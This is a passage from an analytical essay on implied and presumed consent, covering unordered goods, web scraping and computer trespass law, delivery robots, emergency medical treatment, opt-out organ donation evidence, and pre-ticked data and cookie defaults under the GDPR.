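Suppose that a week after the lamp arrives, the shop sends a matching shade that the householder never ordered, with an invoice and a note asking her to pay for it or return it within 14 days. The courier did nothing wrong by walking up the path, but the permission to deliver a parcel to her door does not allow the shop to charge her for what is inside.

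Under the US Code's *Mailing of unordered merchandise* (1970), mailing people goods they didn't order is an unfair trade practice, and the recipient may keep, use or throw away the goods as a gift. The sender must attach a notice saying so and may not send a bill or a demand for payment. The law makes exceptions for clearly marked free samples and for goods that charities send when asking for donations, but the recipient may keep those without paying too. Goods count as unordered if they were sent without the recipient's "prior expressed request or consent". A carrier therefore needs only implied consent to approach the door, but the sender needs express consent to charge for the goods.

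The British rule has a similar effect. The 2024 Act forbids traders from demanding that consumers pay for, return or safely store products they were sent but did not request. The 2008 regulations, as amended, state explicitly that a consumer's failure to respond is not consent to do any of these things. According to MyLawyer's *Unfair commercial practices*, consumers can use the remedies in the old regulations until those in the new Act take effect.

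The householder's silence does not count as agreement, even though the shop, like Simmons's chairman, gave a clear deadline and a way to refuse. The board members had joined a body whose chairman could put questions to them, whereas the householder never gave the shop any standing to set her a deadline. Refusing is also a chore, since she would have to repack the shade and take it to the post office. If silence could bind her on those terms, any company could give her work by mailing her things she hadn't ordered.

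Even when a customer does order something, British law requires more than conduct that implies her agreement. Business Companion's *Consumer contracts*, a guide for traders, explains that a customer who orders online must expressly acknowledge that the order obliges her to pay. An order button must carry words such as "buy now" or "pay now". If the seller doesn't meet this requirement, the contract does not bind the customer.

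### Open web pages and locked accounts

Kerr applies the reasoning about front doors to computers. US federal law and the laws of all fifty states make unauthorized access to a computer a crime, but the statutes barely define what makes access unauthorized. He argues that ordinary trespass statutes are just as vague and work only because people share an understanding of which entries are welcome. That understanding covers the nature of the space, the means of entry and who may use that means. For example, customers may enter a shop through an unlocked door but not through a window.

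On this view, a public web page is open by convention. A web server replies to anyone who sends it a correctly addressed request, without checking who they are, and Kerr compares publishing a page to selling goods at a public fair. Once a site requires a password, only the account holder and the holder's agents may log in, and guessing the password is like picking a lock. Amazon and Perplexity are disputing, among other things, whether an AI shopper counts as such an agent.

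Kerr classes weaker obstacles as speed bumps, including terms of use, hard-to-guess addresses, limits that depend on cookies, and blocks on particular IP addresses. In one of his examples, Andrew Auernheimer helped write a program that guessed the long serial numbers in AT&T web addresses and collected data from more than 100,000 of them. Kerr, who represented Auernheimer, thinks this access was authorized because AT&T had put the pages on the open web without a login. The appeals court reversed the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place, and it did not decide whether the access was authorized.

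Kerr's treatment of blocked visitors fits badly with his account of shops. The classified-advertising site Craigslist sent a company called 3Taps a letter telling it to stop copying advertisements, and blocked its IP addresses. 3Taps kept copying from other addresses. Judge Charles Breyer ruled that any person of ordinary intelligence would have understood that Craigslist had revoked permission. Kerr replies that IP addresses change all the time in normal use, so a block keeps nobody out, and that an owner who publishes to the world cannot exclude particular readers just by saying so. In 2019 a federal appeals court took a similar view in hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, holding that copying public profiles against LinkedIn's express wishes probably did not break the federal law.

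This is a poor guide to whether the owner consents, though it may be a sensible limit on a criminal statute that can send people to prison for years. A shopkeeper who tells a customer to leave has withdrawn her permission even if the door stays unlocked, and 3Taps had received a letter refusing it access. Ordinary people seem to distinguish between whether a use is authorized and whether it deserves punishment. In a survey by Matthew Kugler that Kerr reports, 593 American adults rated how far various computer users had authorization, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). An employee who checked the weather on a work computer for personal reasons scored only 2.32 on average, yet 60 per cent of respondents wanted no punishment for it at all. An AI agent that wants to respect other people's boundaries, and not merely avoid prosecution, should accept a clear refusal whether or not a password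 enforces it.

Some scholars doubt that the comparison with physical places helps. Kerr quotes Mark Lemley, who wrote in 2003 that a moment's thought shows the analogy is weak. When someone opens a web page, their computer requests a copy of some data and another computer sends it. The person does not go anywhere, and ten thousand people can do this at once without getting in each other's way. People can also adapt the analogy to suit their own case. In the Auernheimer case, the government compared AT&T's site to a house with an unlocked door, while the defence argued that AT&T had made the information available to everyone. Kerr answers that courts cannot avoid such comparisons, because "authorization" means nothing until somebody supplies a norm. His argument shows that judges need some norm for the web, but not that they should borrow one from houses or shops.

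### When the caller is a machine

Delivery robots and drones raise the question of implied permission at actual front doors. The customary licence to approach a door developed around human callers, and some of its limits went unspoken because they could not exceed them.

Neither opinion in Jardines sets a limit on how often a caller may come to the door. Human callers gave little need for one, since a seller who spends the evening on one doorstep cannot visit the others. If a company sent a small robot to every house in a street each evening to ask whether anyone had a parcel to return, each visit might last fifteen seconds and comply with every term that Scalia listed. After a month, the householder would have answered the door thirty times, or 120 times if three rival companies copied the idea.

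This problem arose earlier on the web. Ticket sellers use CAPTCHAs, distorted words that a visitor must type to get past, because automated programs can make thousands of requests at once. Kerr thinks it is a close case whether a program that solves the puzzle trespasses, but concludes that it does not, because a person behind each request could have typed the words by hand and the site shows the answer to everybody. This argument works for one request but works badly for the ten-thousandth, because no person would have made that many by hand and the site's owner put up the puzzle to stop requests in such numbers.

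British law regulates remote solicitation more strictly than home visits. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, persistent and unwanted solicitation by phone, email or any other remote means is unfair in itself, unless it is justified to enforce a contract. The corresponding rule for home visits applies only after the consumer has asked the trader to leave or stay away. This difference makes some sense if visits are expensive and therefore rare. Robots would remove that reason, so a company that sends them should treat its permission to visit as limited in frequency, without waiting for each household to complain.

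Recording is harder to judge. A human courier soon forgets what the porch looked like, but a robot needs cameras to find the step, and its footage can be stored, searched and sold. In her concurring opinion in Jardines, Kagan wrote that a stranger who stands on the porch without knocking and looks through the windows with extremely powerful binoculars would be both trespassing and invading the occupants' privacy. She relied on Kyllo v. United States, an earlier decision about thermal cameras, which restricts the government's use of devices "not in general public use" to learn details of a home. These constitutional rules do not bind private courier companies, but the judges based their account of what visitors may do on custom, which applies to everyone.

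Kagan's test would protect householders less as delivery robots become common, because their cameras will then be in general public use. Scalia's approach avoids this weakness because it depends on what the visitor came to do, and once the visitor has physically intruded, the age of the equipment is irrelevant. Its own weakness is that a visitor's purpose can be hard to observe. The Court could infer the detectives' purpose from the dog's behaviour, but a householder cannot tell by looking whether a robot deletes its video after each delivery or sends it to an advertising firm.

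Many visits will have two purposes. The majority said that wanting to discover information does not spoil a visit that is otherwise within the licence, but it condemned people who enter only to search. A robot that delivers a lamp and also maps the windows falls between these two cases. The natural reading of the custom is that the householder has accepted whatever recording the delivery needs, such as a photograph showing that the lamp arrived. Keeping pictures of her windows for some other use goes beyond that permission, so the company should ask her separately.

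There may be no convention for drone deliveries. Alito's visitor keeps to the path, but a drone has no path, and it might lower a parcel onto the lawn, which he said visitors may not cross. Kerr's test of intended function does not help either. People recognize a front door as the way in because builders put it there for that purpose, but nobody lays out an ordinary lawn to receive aircraft. A householder who chose drone delivery when she ordered gave express consent for her own lawn, so no convention is needed. Her consent does not cover flying low over the neighbour's garden or filming the neighbour's children.

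### Whether a company can create a convention

A company that finds no convention in its favour may be tempted to act as if one existed, hoping that people will get used to it. Sellers of unordered goods tried something similar by treating a kept parcel as a sign of agreement. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Unordered Merchandise* describes fine print stating that anyone who accepts a "free" item joins a club with regular payments. The people who received the parcels did not see keeping them as agreement, and under state and federal law they owed nothing.

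Website owners have made similar declarations in their terms of use. Kerr cites a study in which 1.4 per cent of users fully read the software licence agreements they had to accept. He also notes that prosecutors charged Lori Drew over a MySpace profile that broke the site's rule on truthful information, although one of MySpace's founders had given a false age on his own profile. Since few users read such terms in full and even a founder broke one, the terms don't reflect a shared understanding, and they don't meet Bolinger's requirement that people generally know what their behaviour communicates.

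Yet interested parties often help create conventions. Shopkeepers gained from the custom that an unlocked shop is open to all. Courts can also shape conventions deliberately. A 2015 draft of *Norms of Computer Trespass* claimed that the lines become "surprisingly clear" once one identifies the correct norms of computer use. By the published version, Kerr considered those norms unsettled and urged judges to choose good rules in the hope that people would come to share them. A judge, unlike a courier company, at least hears both sides before choosing.

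Holmes wrote of the habits of the country, which suggests that implied permission must rest on more than the habits of the person who wants to come in. Suppose a courier company's robots start opening unlocked porch doors to leave parcels inside, and nine householders in ten say nothing. Some of them never noticed, some disliked it but could not find out where to complain, and some were glad, so the company could not infer that 90 per cent of its customers accept the practice. Their silence would be better evidence if the company had told everyone beforehand and let them refuse with one tap. For the customers who read the message, silence could then meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. Those customers would still have consented only to that company's deliveries, so a rival could not rely on their consent.

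A convention would exist once householders themselves used the practice to tell callers what they wanted. A door knocker works as an invitation because the owner of the house hung it there, knowing how visitors would take it. Drone companies might one day persuade people to put a marked mat on the lawn when they are willing to receive parcels by air. The companies might even give the mats away, but householders would have to put them out themselves. If enough people came to understand the mat, putting one out would be implied consent to a delivery, and taking it in would end that consent.

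## Patients who cannot answer: emergency treatment and deemed consent to organ donation

The visitor who fainted in the householder's hall gave no sign of agreement when the robot pressed a dressing to his head, and no convention could supply one. Hospitals treat people in his position every day. In some countries they may also take organs for transplant from people who died without saying whether they wanted to donate. Both practices rely on presumed, or deemed, consent, which is much easier to defend for emergency treatment than for organ donation.

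### What an emergency permits

The American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law, published in 1979, sets two conditions for acting without consent in an emergency. First, acting before anyone can get consent from the patient, or from someone entitled to decide for him, must be necessary, or appear necessary, to prevent harm to him. Second, the person acting must have no reason to believe that the patient would refuse if he could answer. American courts have often called this implied consent, although the patient has done nothing to imply it.

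English law lets doctors treat patients who cannot decide for themselves without pretending that they have consented. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a doctor who reasonably believes that a patient cannot make a decision may give treatment that is in the patient's best interests. She must consider the patient's wishes, beliefs and values, as far as she can reasonably discover them, and whether he will recover in time to make the decision himself. The Act protects her from liability as if he had consented.

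An emergency justifies only the treatment it makes necessary, as two Canadian cases show. In Marshall v. Curry (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it because he thought it endangered the patient's life. The court held that he had acted lawfully. In Murray v. McMurchy (1949), a doctor performing a caesarean found tumours in the wall of the woman's uterus and tied her fallopian tubes to spare her the risk of another pregnancy. The court held him liable because that risk was not immediate and she could have decided for herself once she woke up.

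A known refusal overrides the presumption of consent. In 1979 Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital after a car crash. A nurse found a card in her purse identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness who refused blood under any circumstances. Dr David Shulman knew about the card but gave her transfusions, which he believed she needed to survive. She recovered, sued him and won $20,000, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990. Shulman had argued that he couldn't be sure the card still expressed her wishes, or that she had understood the danger when she signed it. The court rejected this argument because nothing suggested that she had changed her mind.

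Presumed consent is a guess about what the patient wants, and Malette had already made her wishes clear. It is harder to decide how much proof of a refusal a doctor may demand. The 2005 Act is stricter than the Ontario court was. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment binds an English doctor only if it is in writing, is signed by the patient and a witness, and states that it applies even if life is at risk. Malette's card had no witness. A strict rule protects people who signed a refusal years ago and forgot it, but it will sometimes override people who meant what they signed.

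### Donors who never answered

Organ donation cannot help the donor medically, so a doctor cannot justify it by the donor's need for treatment. It helps patients waiting for a transplant, 434 of whom died in the UK in 2025/26 (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026). Their need is a strong reason to want more donors, but it is not evidence that a particular person who has died wanted to donate.

Simmons's exception for people who could not answer covers the man on the hall floor, but it does not cover a woman who dies at 60, because she could have been asked about organ donation at any time in her more than forty years as an adult.

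Wales was the first part of the UK to presume consent to organ donation, from 1 December 2015. England followed on 20 May 2020, and Scotland and Northern Ireland now have similar laws. The Dutch law, also an opt-out default, took effect on 1 July 2020 but handles silence differently from the UK laws. The details for Wales and England come from NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025), and most of the Dutch ones from Jansen, Wind and colleagues' *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (2026).

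| | Wales and England | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Who the default covers | Adults ordinarily resident there who have lived there for more than 12 months | All residents aged 18 and over |
| Who falls outside it | Children, recent arrivals, and people who for a significant period before death could not have understood deemed consent | Children |
| How to refuse | On the Organ Donor Register, or by telling someone | By recording "No" in the Donor Register |
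| Other choices | Opt in, or appoint a representative to decide | "Yes", or leave the decision to relatives or a named person |
| What silence means | Deemed consent, with no entry in the register | An entry of "No objection" |

If a woman dies in intensive care in Leeds and the organ donor register has no entry for her, the specialist nurse asks her family whether she ever said anything about donation. If she had told her sister that she didn't want to donate, deemed consent does not apply and her organs are not taken. If she had said she wanted to donate, that counts as express consent. If she had said nothing and was not in an excluded group, the law treats her as having consented. The nurse then asks the family to support that decision. They may still refuse, and in practice the hospital will accept their refusal, which is why people call these laws "soft" opt-outs.

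McLaughlin and Mays, who worked on the independent evaluation of the English law, explain in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* (2024) that the presumption also covers only common transplants, such as hearts, kidneys and livers, and not rare or novel transplants or research. Those uses require express consent, usually from a relative. They point out that staff often don't know at the time what will happen to an organ, so a nurse relying on deemed consent for a kidney may have to ask a second set of questions about everything else.

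The Dutch government wrote to adults who were not on the register and asked them to choose. If they did not reply to the letter or a reminder, the register recorded "No objection", which they could change at any time. This is much closer to Simmons's board meeting, because people were asked a question and given a way to answer it and a deadline. Someone who read both letters and did not reply has arguably given tacit consent, but the register shows the same entry for someone who threw the letters away unread and so has not consented.

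### The case for presuming a yes

Supporters of deemed consent argue that most people are willing to donate but never get round to saying so. The year after the English law changed, Parnaby reported the results of an NHS survey of 1,800 people in *NHS launches TV advert urging families to talk about organ donation*. 80% were willing to donate, but only 39% had spoken about their decision. If the hospital has to guess, it seems reasonable to guess what most people want.

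The philosopher Michael Gill argued in *Presumed Consent, Autonomy, and Organ Donation* (2004) that leaving organs in the body of someone who wanted to donate goes against that person's wishes, just as taking them from someone who didn't want to donate does. He concluded that policy should aim for the fewest total mistakes of both kinds.

Whether presuming consent makes fewer mistakes than presuming refusal depends heavily on the survey. Of every 100 people in England, about 40 have registered a yes and 4 a no. If 80 of the 100 are willing to donate, the 56 who have registered neither include 40 willing people and 16 unwilling ones, so presuming consent makes 16 mistakes and presuming refusal makes 40. But people may tell a survey that they would donate without having thought much about it. If only 60 were willing, the 56 would include 20 willing people and 36 unwilling ones, and presuming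 consent would make more mistakes. The two policies make equal numbers of mistakes when 68 of the 100 are willing.

The Dutch register suggests that this threshold is uncomfortably close. Jansen and colleagues report that in January 2026, 34% of Dutch adults had registered "Yes", 31% "No" and 24% "No objection", while 11% had left the decision to someone else. Even if everyone who did not refuse was willing, the total is 69%. The two populations differ, and many of the Dutch had to choose during a pandemic, but 31% is far above the 4% who have opted out in England. Some of that gap must exist because only the Dutch government wrote to people to ask for their decision.

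Gill's argument also assumes that the two mistakes are equally bad, which is open to dispute. A hospital that leaves a willing donor's kidneys in place fails to carry out her wish, but only a hospital that removes an unwilling person's kidneys does something that required permission. Someone who thinks removing an unwilling person's kidneys is twice as bad should favor presumed consent only if at least 67 in every 100 people are willing to donate, which is just below the survey's figure.

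### Whether refusing is easy

A default is easier to justify when opting out is simple. In England, people can refuse to donate their organs in a few minutes on the NHS website or app, or by telling a relative, and they face no penalty for doing so. This meets Simmons's requirements that objecting be easy and have no terrible consequences.

His first requirement was that the silent person know that consent is in question, and English law does badly on this. McLaughlin and Mays found that the public still does not understand deemed consent and that the campaigns to explain it were ineffective. The process also prompts people to opt in far more often than to opt out. According to Jansen and colleagues, about 89% of opt-in registrations come through driving licence applications or renewals, where nobody can register an opt-out. A person who objects has to know that her silence counts as a yes,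 and then go to the website or app of her own accord.

The opt-out register misses many refusals. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on the Potential Donor Audit* (2025) covers people aged up to 80 who died in UK intensive care units and emergency departments. It lists the main reason each of 1,198 families did not support donation in 2024/25. In 57 cases the patient had registered an opt-out, and in 243 the family said the patient had previously expressed a wish not to donate. If hospitals had relied only on the register, they would have treated most of those 243 people as willing donors. Some relatives may have misremembered or attributed their own feelings to the patient, but probably not all of them did.

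A refusal also has to reach whoever will act on it. CBS News' *Changes in organ donor status can fall through cracks in the system* describes Raven Kinser, who had registered as a donor and later ticked a box on a Virginia driving licence application to withdraw. She died six months later, at 25, and her parents say they found out that the box had made no difference. The United States has no clear national way to ensure that a refusal in one state cancels an earlier registration in another. Kinser's original consent was express, so presumed consent did not cause this failure, but an opt-out system would depend even more heavily on records of refusal.

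### How families respond

In 2024/25 the British audit recorded 2,911 conversations with families. Families agreed to donation in 86% of cases where the patient had registered an opt-in, but in only 48% of cases where the law deemed consent. 175 families overruled an express decision to donate, whether registered or spoken, and 520 refused where consent was deemed. No donation went ahead in the 316 cases where the patient had expressed a refusal.

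The figures for the following year were slightly worse. Families agreed to donation in 57% of all cases in 2025/26, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. They refused in 602 of the 1,092 cases of deemed consent, so they agreed in 45%. Another 167 families overruled a known wish to donate.

The gap between 86% and 48% shows that relatives do not regard deemed consent as the patient's own decision. Interviews for the evaluation also found that many families saw themselves as the main decision-makers, although the 2019 Act was meant to take that role from them. The gap does not measure the effect of registering, because people who register probably come from families that already think well of donation, and registering would not make a reluctant family enthusiastic.

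In *Hidden flaws*, the psychologist Eamonn Ferguson describes a study in which relatives were less likely to agree to donation under deemed consent. The difference was explained by anticipated regret, meaning how bad relatives expected to feel if they refused and this turned out to be the wrong decision. They were also less certain of what the patient wanted, but this did not explain the lower rate of agreement. A sister who refuses after her brother registered a yes knows that she is going against his wishes. If he never answered, she probably expects to blame herself less for refusing.

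There is a reasonable case for ignoring families who overrule a registered yes, because they are replacing the patient's answer with their own. That case is much weaker when consent is only deemed, because the family may be the only source of evidence about what she would have wanted. McLaughlin and Mays describe the law as an unsuccessful attempt to respect both the patient's decision and the family's power to override it. They recommend giving registered decisions more legal weight, which would settle the matter for people who have expressed a decision but not for those who haven't.

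### Whether opt-out laws produce more donors

Much of the enthusiasm for these laws goes back to *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, a short 2003 article by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. They found that countries' registration rates averaged six times as high under opt-out as under opt-in. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent example: 99.5% of Austrians count as registered donors, against 36% of Germans. But an opt-out system counts everyone who did nothing as registered, so its registration rate is high almost by definition and doesn't show that more people donated.

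NHS Blood and Transplant tried to measure the effect of England's opt-out law on consent rates. It agreed the study plan in February 2020, before the pandemic. The consent rate had been rising for years, and the statisticians projected that it would reach 73% without the law. They assumed that the law would add 5 points, bringing it to 78%. They allowed two years for the law to become established, then examined the first 1,161 conversations with families after that, from May to November 2022. Families consented in 61% of them, according to the *Evaluation of the impact of opt out legislation on consent rates in England* (2023).

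The 17-point shortfall is large, but the 78% target was built from an extrapolated trend and an assumption, so missing it does not mean that the law lowered consent by that much. The evaluation also compared 20,151 conversations from before and after the change, adjusting for factors such as the patient's ethnicity and religion, the type of death and the presence of a specialist nurse. The odds of consent were 29% lower after the change. This comparison can show that consent became less likely after May 2020, but according to the evaluation, it may never be possible to separate the effect of the law from that of the pandemic.

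Jansen and colleagues compared England with the Netherlands over a longer period. In England, families agreed in 69% of cases in 2020 and 57% in 2025. In the Netherlands, the rate was between 42% and 48% in the last years of the old system, rose to 60% in 2021, and fell to 56% by 2025.

The Dutch consent rate improved mostly because of a change in which families were asked. Once people had registered a no, hospitals often stopped approaching their families, which removed many certain refusals from the calculation. Suppose a hospital asks 100 families and 45 agree. If 25 of the patients whose families refused had instead registered a no, the hospital would ask only 75 families. The same 45 would agree, and the consent rate would rise from 45% to 60% with no additional donors.

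To avoid this problem, the researchers also calculated consent as a share of all potential donors, including those who had refused in advance. They compared 2017–2019 with 2022–2025, leaving out the two worst years of the pandemic. In the Netherlands the share rose from about 34% to 36%, which could easily be chance. In England it fell from about 37% to 36%, a small but statistically significant drop. When a Dutch register entry read "No objection", families declined more often than they agreed, much as English families do when the law deems consent.

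The broadest study, by Güntürkün and colleagues, followed 24 countries from 2000 to 2023. Six switched to opt-out (Slovakia, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland), and 18 kept opt-in. The researchers compared the change in each switching country with the change in the others over the same years, so that anything affecting all of them equally would cancel out. The estimated average effect of switching was 1.21 more deceased donors per million people, or 7%, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.70 to a gain of 3.12. Argentina and Wales gained about 5 per million each, while England lost about 3.

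They also found that the number of living donors, most of whom give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million people, or 29%. They suggest that people who hear about an opt-out law assume the shortage is over. In a survey, Austrians were less willing than Germans to give an organ to a friend or a stranger while alive, though equally willing to give one to a family member. I am less confident in the size of the fall because half of the switches happened in 2020 and 2021, when living donation was especially vulnerable to the pandemic. Comparing the switching countries with the rest removes the pandemic's effect only if it hit the switching countries no harder. The estimates for Slovakia, Argentina and Wales, which switched long before the pandemic, also suggest a fall, although none of the three is conclusive on its own.

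### The pandemic and other causes

The timing of the decline in Britain suggests that deemed consent laws did not cause all of it. *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* (O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared consent rates in the spring quarters of 2019 and 2023. The rate fell from 68.3% to 63.2% in England, from 63.0% to 60.5% in Scotland and from 63.6% to 56.3% in Wales. Wales had had its law since 2015, so a new law cannot explain why its rate fell at the same time as England's. The researchers think the pandemic is a more likely cause. Wales had fewer than 50 eligible donors in a quarter, so its figures are weak evidence.

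Consent also fell in Australia, where people still opt in, so an opt-out law didn't cause the fall there. DonateLife's *The 2025 Australian donation and transplantation data is now available* gives a consent rate of 60% in 2018 and 53% in 2025.

The pandemic alone does not easily explain the British decline. The consent rate peaked at 69% in 2020/21, the first year of both the pandemic and the English law, and has fallen every year since, which suggests a slower cause. One such cause may be declining trust in the health service. Jansen and colleagues cite polls in which 70% of respondents rated the NHS as good in 2020, while more than 60% have rated it as bad since October 2022. They found a correlation of 0.73 between opinion of the NHS and family consent. Any two things that decline over the same few years will correlate, so this result is a reason to investigate whether trust affects consent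 but does not show that it does.

The number of donors can also fall for reasons unrelated to consent. A board paper from NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) put the pool of potential donors 18% below its pre-pandemic level. Treating silence as consent cannot provide organs from patients who survive or who die in ways that make donation impossible.

On this evidence, the opt-out laws have done little to raise donation and may have done some harm. The officials who run the British system seem to have drawn a similar lesson. In another board paper, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) says that deemed consent "should be the exception" and that express consent is preferable because it secures the family's support. In August 2026 the organisation set out to add a million people to the register by the end of the year.

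A working group that it chaired jointly with the health department went further, and advised against mentioning the law to grieving families or, unless legally required, in public advertising. This may be good advice for a nurse speaking to a newly bereaved family. As a publicity policy, it undermines the argument for presuming consent, because silence can count as consent only among people who know it will be treated that way, and less publicity means fewer people know.

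### Predicting the patient's answer

If the problem with presumed consent is that guesses about patients' wishes are often wrong, more accurate guesses might help. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only 68% of the time, usually in hypothetical scenarios. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate what an incapacitated patient wanted from the known preferences of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a sample of her demographic group.

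Brian Earp and colleagues answered this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They suggest fine-tuning (further training) a large language model on material specific to one person, such as her writings and earlier treatment decisions. If she later lost the ability to decide, her relatives or doctors could ask the model what she would choose. They argue that this system could be more accurate than one based on demographics, and that its predictions would better reflect her own values and reasons.

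Tests so far don't come close to showing this. In *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations for Surrogate and Proxy Decisions* (2024), Victoria Nolan and colleagues invented 50 incapacitated patients, each with several possible sets of values, and had language models recommend for or against a treatment. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of about 3.6 out of 5 for reflecting the patient's values. This shows that a model can apply values someone has written down for it, but with no real patients, the study couldn't test whether a model predicts what a person would choose.

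A better test would train a model on volunteers' records, have it predict which treatments they would want, and compare its predictions with the volunteers' own answers, which the model had not seen. This test would still be limited because the patients whose answers matter most can't be asked, and healthy people imagining life on a ventilator may not want what they would want once they were ill.

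Suppose tests show that a predictor is right 95% of the time, and it predicts that an unconscious man would accept an operation. He still has not consented, for the same reason that Dworkin's poker player had not agreed to a rule nobody proposed. The prediction is good evidence of his wishes, and the Mental Capacity Act already requires doctors to look for such evidence. But doctors may operate because of the emergency or his best interests, not because of the prediction. If the predictor is wrong, he is entitled to complain that someone did something to his body that he never agreed to, and its accuracy with other patients does not make his complaint less valid.

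While he was well, he could read how the predictor worked, try it on some test questions and sign a statement that his doctors should follow it. A later prediction would then have his standing consent behind it. His signature would be the permission, and his doctors would use the model only to fill in the details. If a second man's equally accurate predictor had been trained on his emails without his knowledge, he would have given no permission, and he might also object to that use of them.

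Using a predictor to find organ donors would be even stranger. If a hospital had enough of a woman's messages to estimate a 90% chance that she would donate, someone could have messaged her to ask while she was alive. The Netherlands asked people across the whole country by letter.

Predictions of refusal should be handled differently. Under the American restatement, doctors may presume consent in an emergency only if they have no reason to believe that the patient would decline. Suppose a predictor flags an unconscious woman as likely to refuse blood because she has written for years about her faith as a Jehovah's Witness. The prediction is a reason to search her purse for a card refusing blood and telephone her husband while the blood is on its way, though it is not itself a refusal and would not satisfy the English rules on signatures and witnesses. If there is no card and nobody answers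 the phone, the doctor should probably give the blood, because if she survives she can at least say what she wanted.

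## Opt-out defaults for personal data and AI training

Websites and apps use opt-out defaults far more often than hospitals do, usually as a pre-ticked box or a setting that starts switched on. When users leave these defaults unchanged, companies often describe that as the users' choice. Whether that description is fair depends on why people leave defaults alone.

### Why people keep a default

Suppose the app for a cleaning robot sends maps of the owner's rooms to the manufacturer by default. Finding the setting and switching it off takes effort. The owner may also take the default as advice, assuming that the manufacturer chose what suits most customers. And once she thinks of sharing as normal, switching it off can feel like a loss. Psychologists call these influences ease, endorsement and endowment. They also apply when the maker of a coding tool turns on automated approval by default.

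Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, uptake was 0.68 standard deviations higher when people had to opt out than when they had to opt in. In yes-or-no choices the difference was about 27 percentage points, so if 40 people in 100 would tick an empty box, about 67 would leave a pre-ticked one ticked.

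The effect varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear increase, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a decrease. To find out why, two trained raters judged how strongly each default worked through each of the three influences. Defaults that looked like advice or the status quo had larger effects, but ratings for ease were not clearly related to the size of the effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against concluding that effort is unimportant, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary this, as in Chile, which once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards and later required a notarized statement.

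An opt-in default can distort choices too. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of participants agreed under an opt-out default and 42% under an opt-in default. When participants had to choose and neither answer was preselected, 79% agreed, which is much closer to the opt-out result. Comparing only the two defaults would not have shown which one was misleading. In the experiments that *The Limits of Defaults* reports, the default made little or no difference when people had longer to decide.

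### What a ticked cookie box reveals

People spend little time on cookie notices. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to track her for advertising. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website, who did not know at first that they were in a study. Those who answered the simplest notices typically did so within four or five seconds.

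In one experiment, some visitors saw a notice listing either purposes, such as analytics and marketing, or companies, with a box beside each. When the boxes were already ticked, around 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything. When the boxes were empty, fewer than 0.1% accepted everything, and between 1% and 4% allowed at least one item. Many visitors ignored the notice.

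The contrast is even sharper among visitors who accepted or declined every purpose on the list. With pre-ticked boxes, 84% of them accepted, compared with 0.2% with empty boxes. To check whether the result held beyond one shop, the researchers obtained about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie notices to other websites. In those records, the figures were 99% and 6%.

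Most of these visitors probably pressed the button that made the notice go away, so the figures don't show that 84% wanted tracking or that 99.8% opposed it. When the notice had equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more visitors accepted than declined, but even this is doubtful evidence of what they wanted. Of 94 people who answered a survey question about declining, 28 expected it to shut them out of the website. Of 61 who explained why they had clicked on a notice, 44 said that the notice annoyed them. Only 110 people took the survey, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that many people clicked "Accept" so that they could read the page.

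Changing a default setting is better evidence of a person's wishes than leaving it alone. A visitor who unticks "Marketing" has noticed the box and decided about it, while one who leaves it ticked may have done neither. Someone who leaves an empty box empty may also have done neither, so a company learns no more about people's wishes from an opt-in default than from an opt-out one. The two defaults differ because the company needs permission, and it cannot get permission from someone who has not answered.

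### The requirement of a clear affirmative act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's rules, adds that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity should not count as consent.

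The leading case began with an online prize draw run by the German company Planet49. To take part, entrants had to tick a box agreeing to hear from sponsors. A second box was already ticked. According to IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising, it covered cookies that would let Planet49 study what people did on its advertising partners' websites and show them advertisements based on it. The German Federation of Consumer Organisations sued, and the German courts referred the question to the EU's highest court.

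The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Planet49 in October 2019 and announced the decision in a press release titled *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019). Planet49's draw predated the GDPR, so the judges started from the older Data Protection Directive, which defined consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes. They held that an indication requires active behaviour. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cookie consent clarity* (2019), they reasoned that nobody could establish objectively whether a user who left the box ticked had agreed, since she might have ignored the message. The judges added that the GDPR now expressly requires active consent.

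This is stricter than Simmons's account of silence. On his view, an entrant who read the text beside the second box, understood it and deliberately left the tick in place would have consented tacitly. The law disregards her consent because Planet49 could not distinguish her from someone who never looked. The stricter rule is reasonable because a willing entrant loses almost nothing by having to click once, while the opposite rule would let a company claim the agreement of people who had never seen the question. Planet49 also controlled the page's design and could have left the box empty.

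A click is not sufficient either. In the same judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) held that a website must tell users how long its cookies last and whether third parties can access them. Someone who accepts "cookies" without being told that another company will read them for two years does not know what she is permitting.

### The soft opt-in

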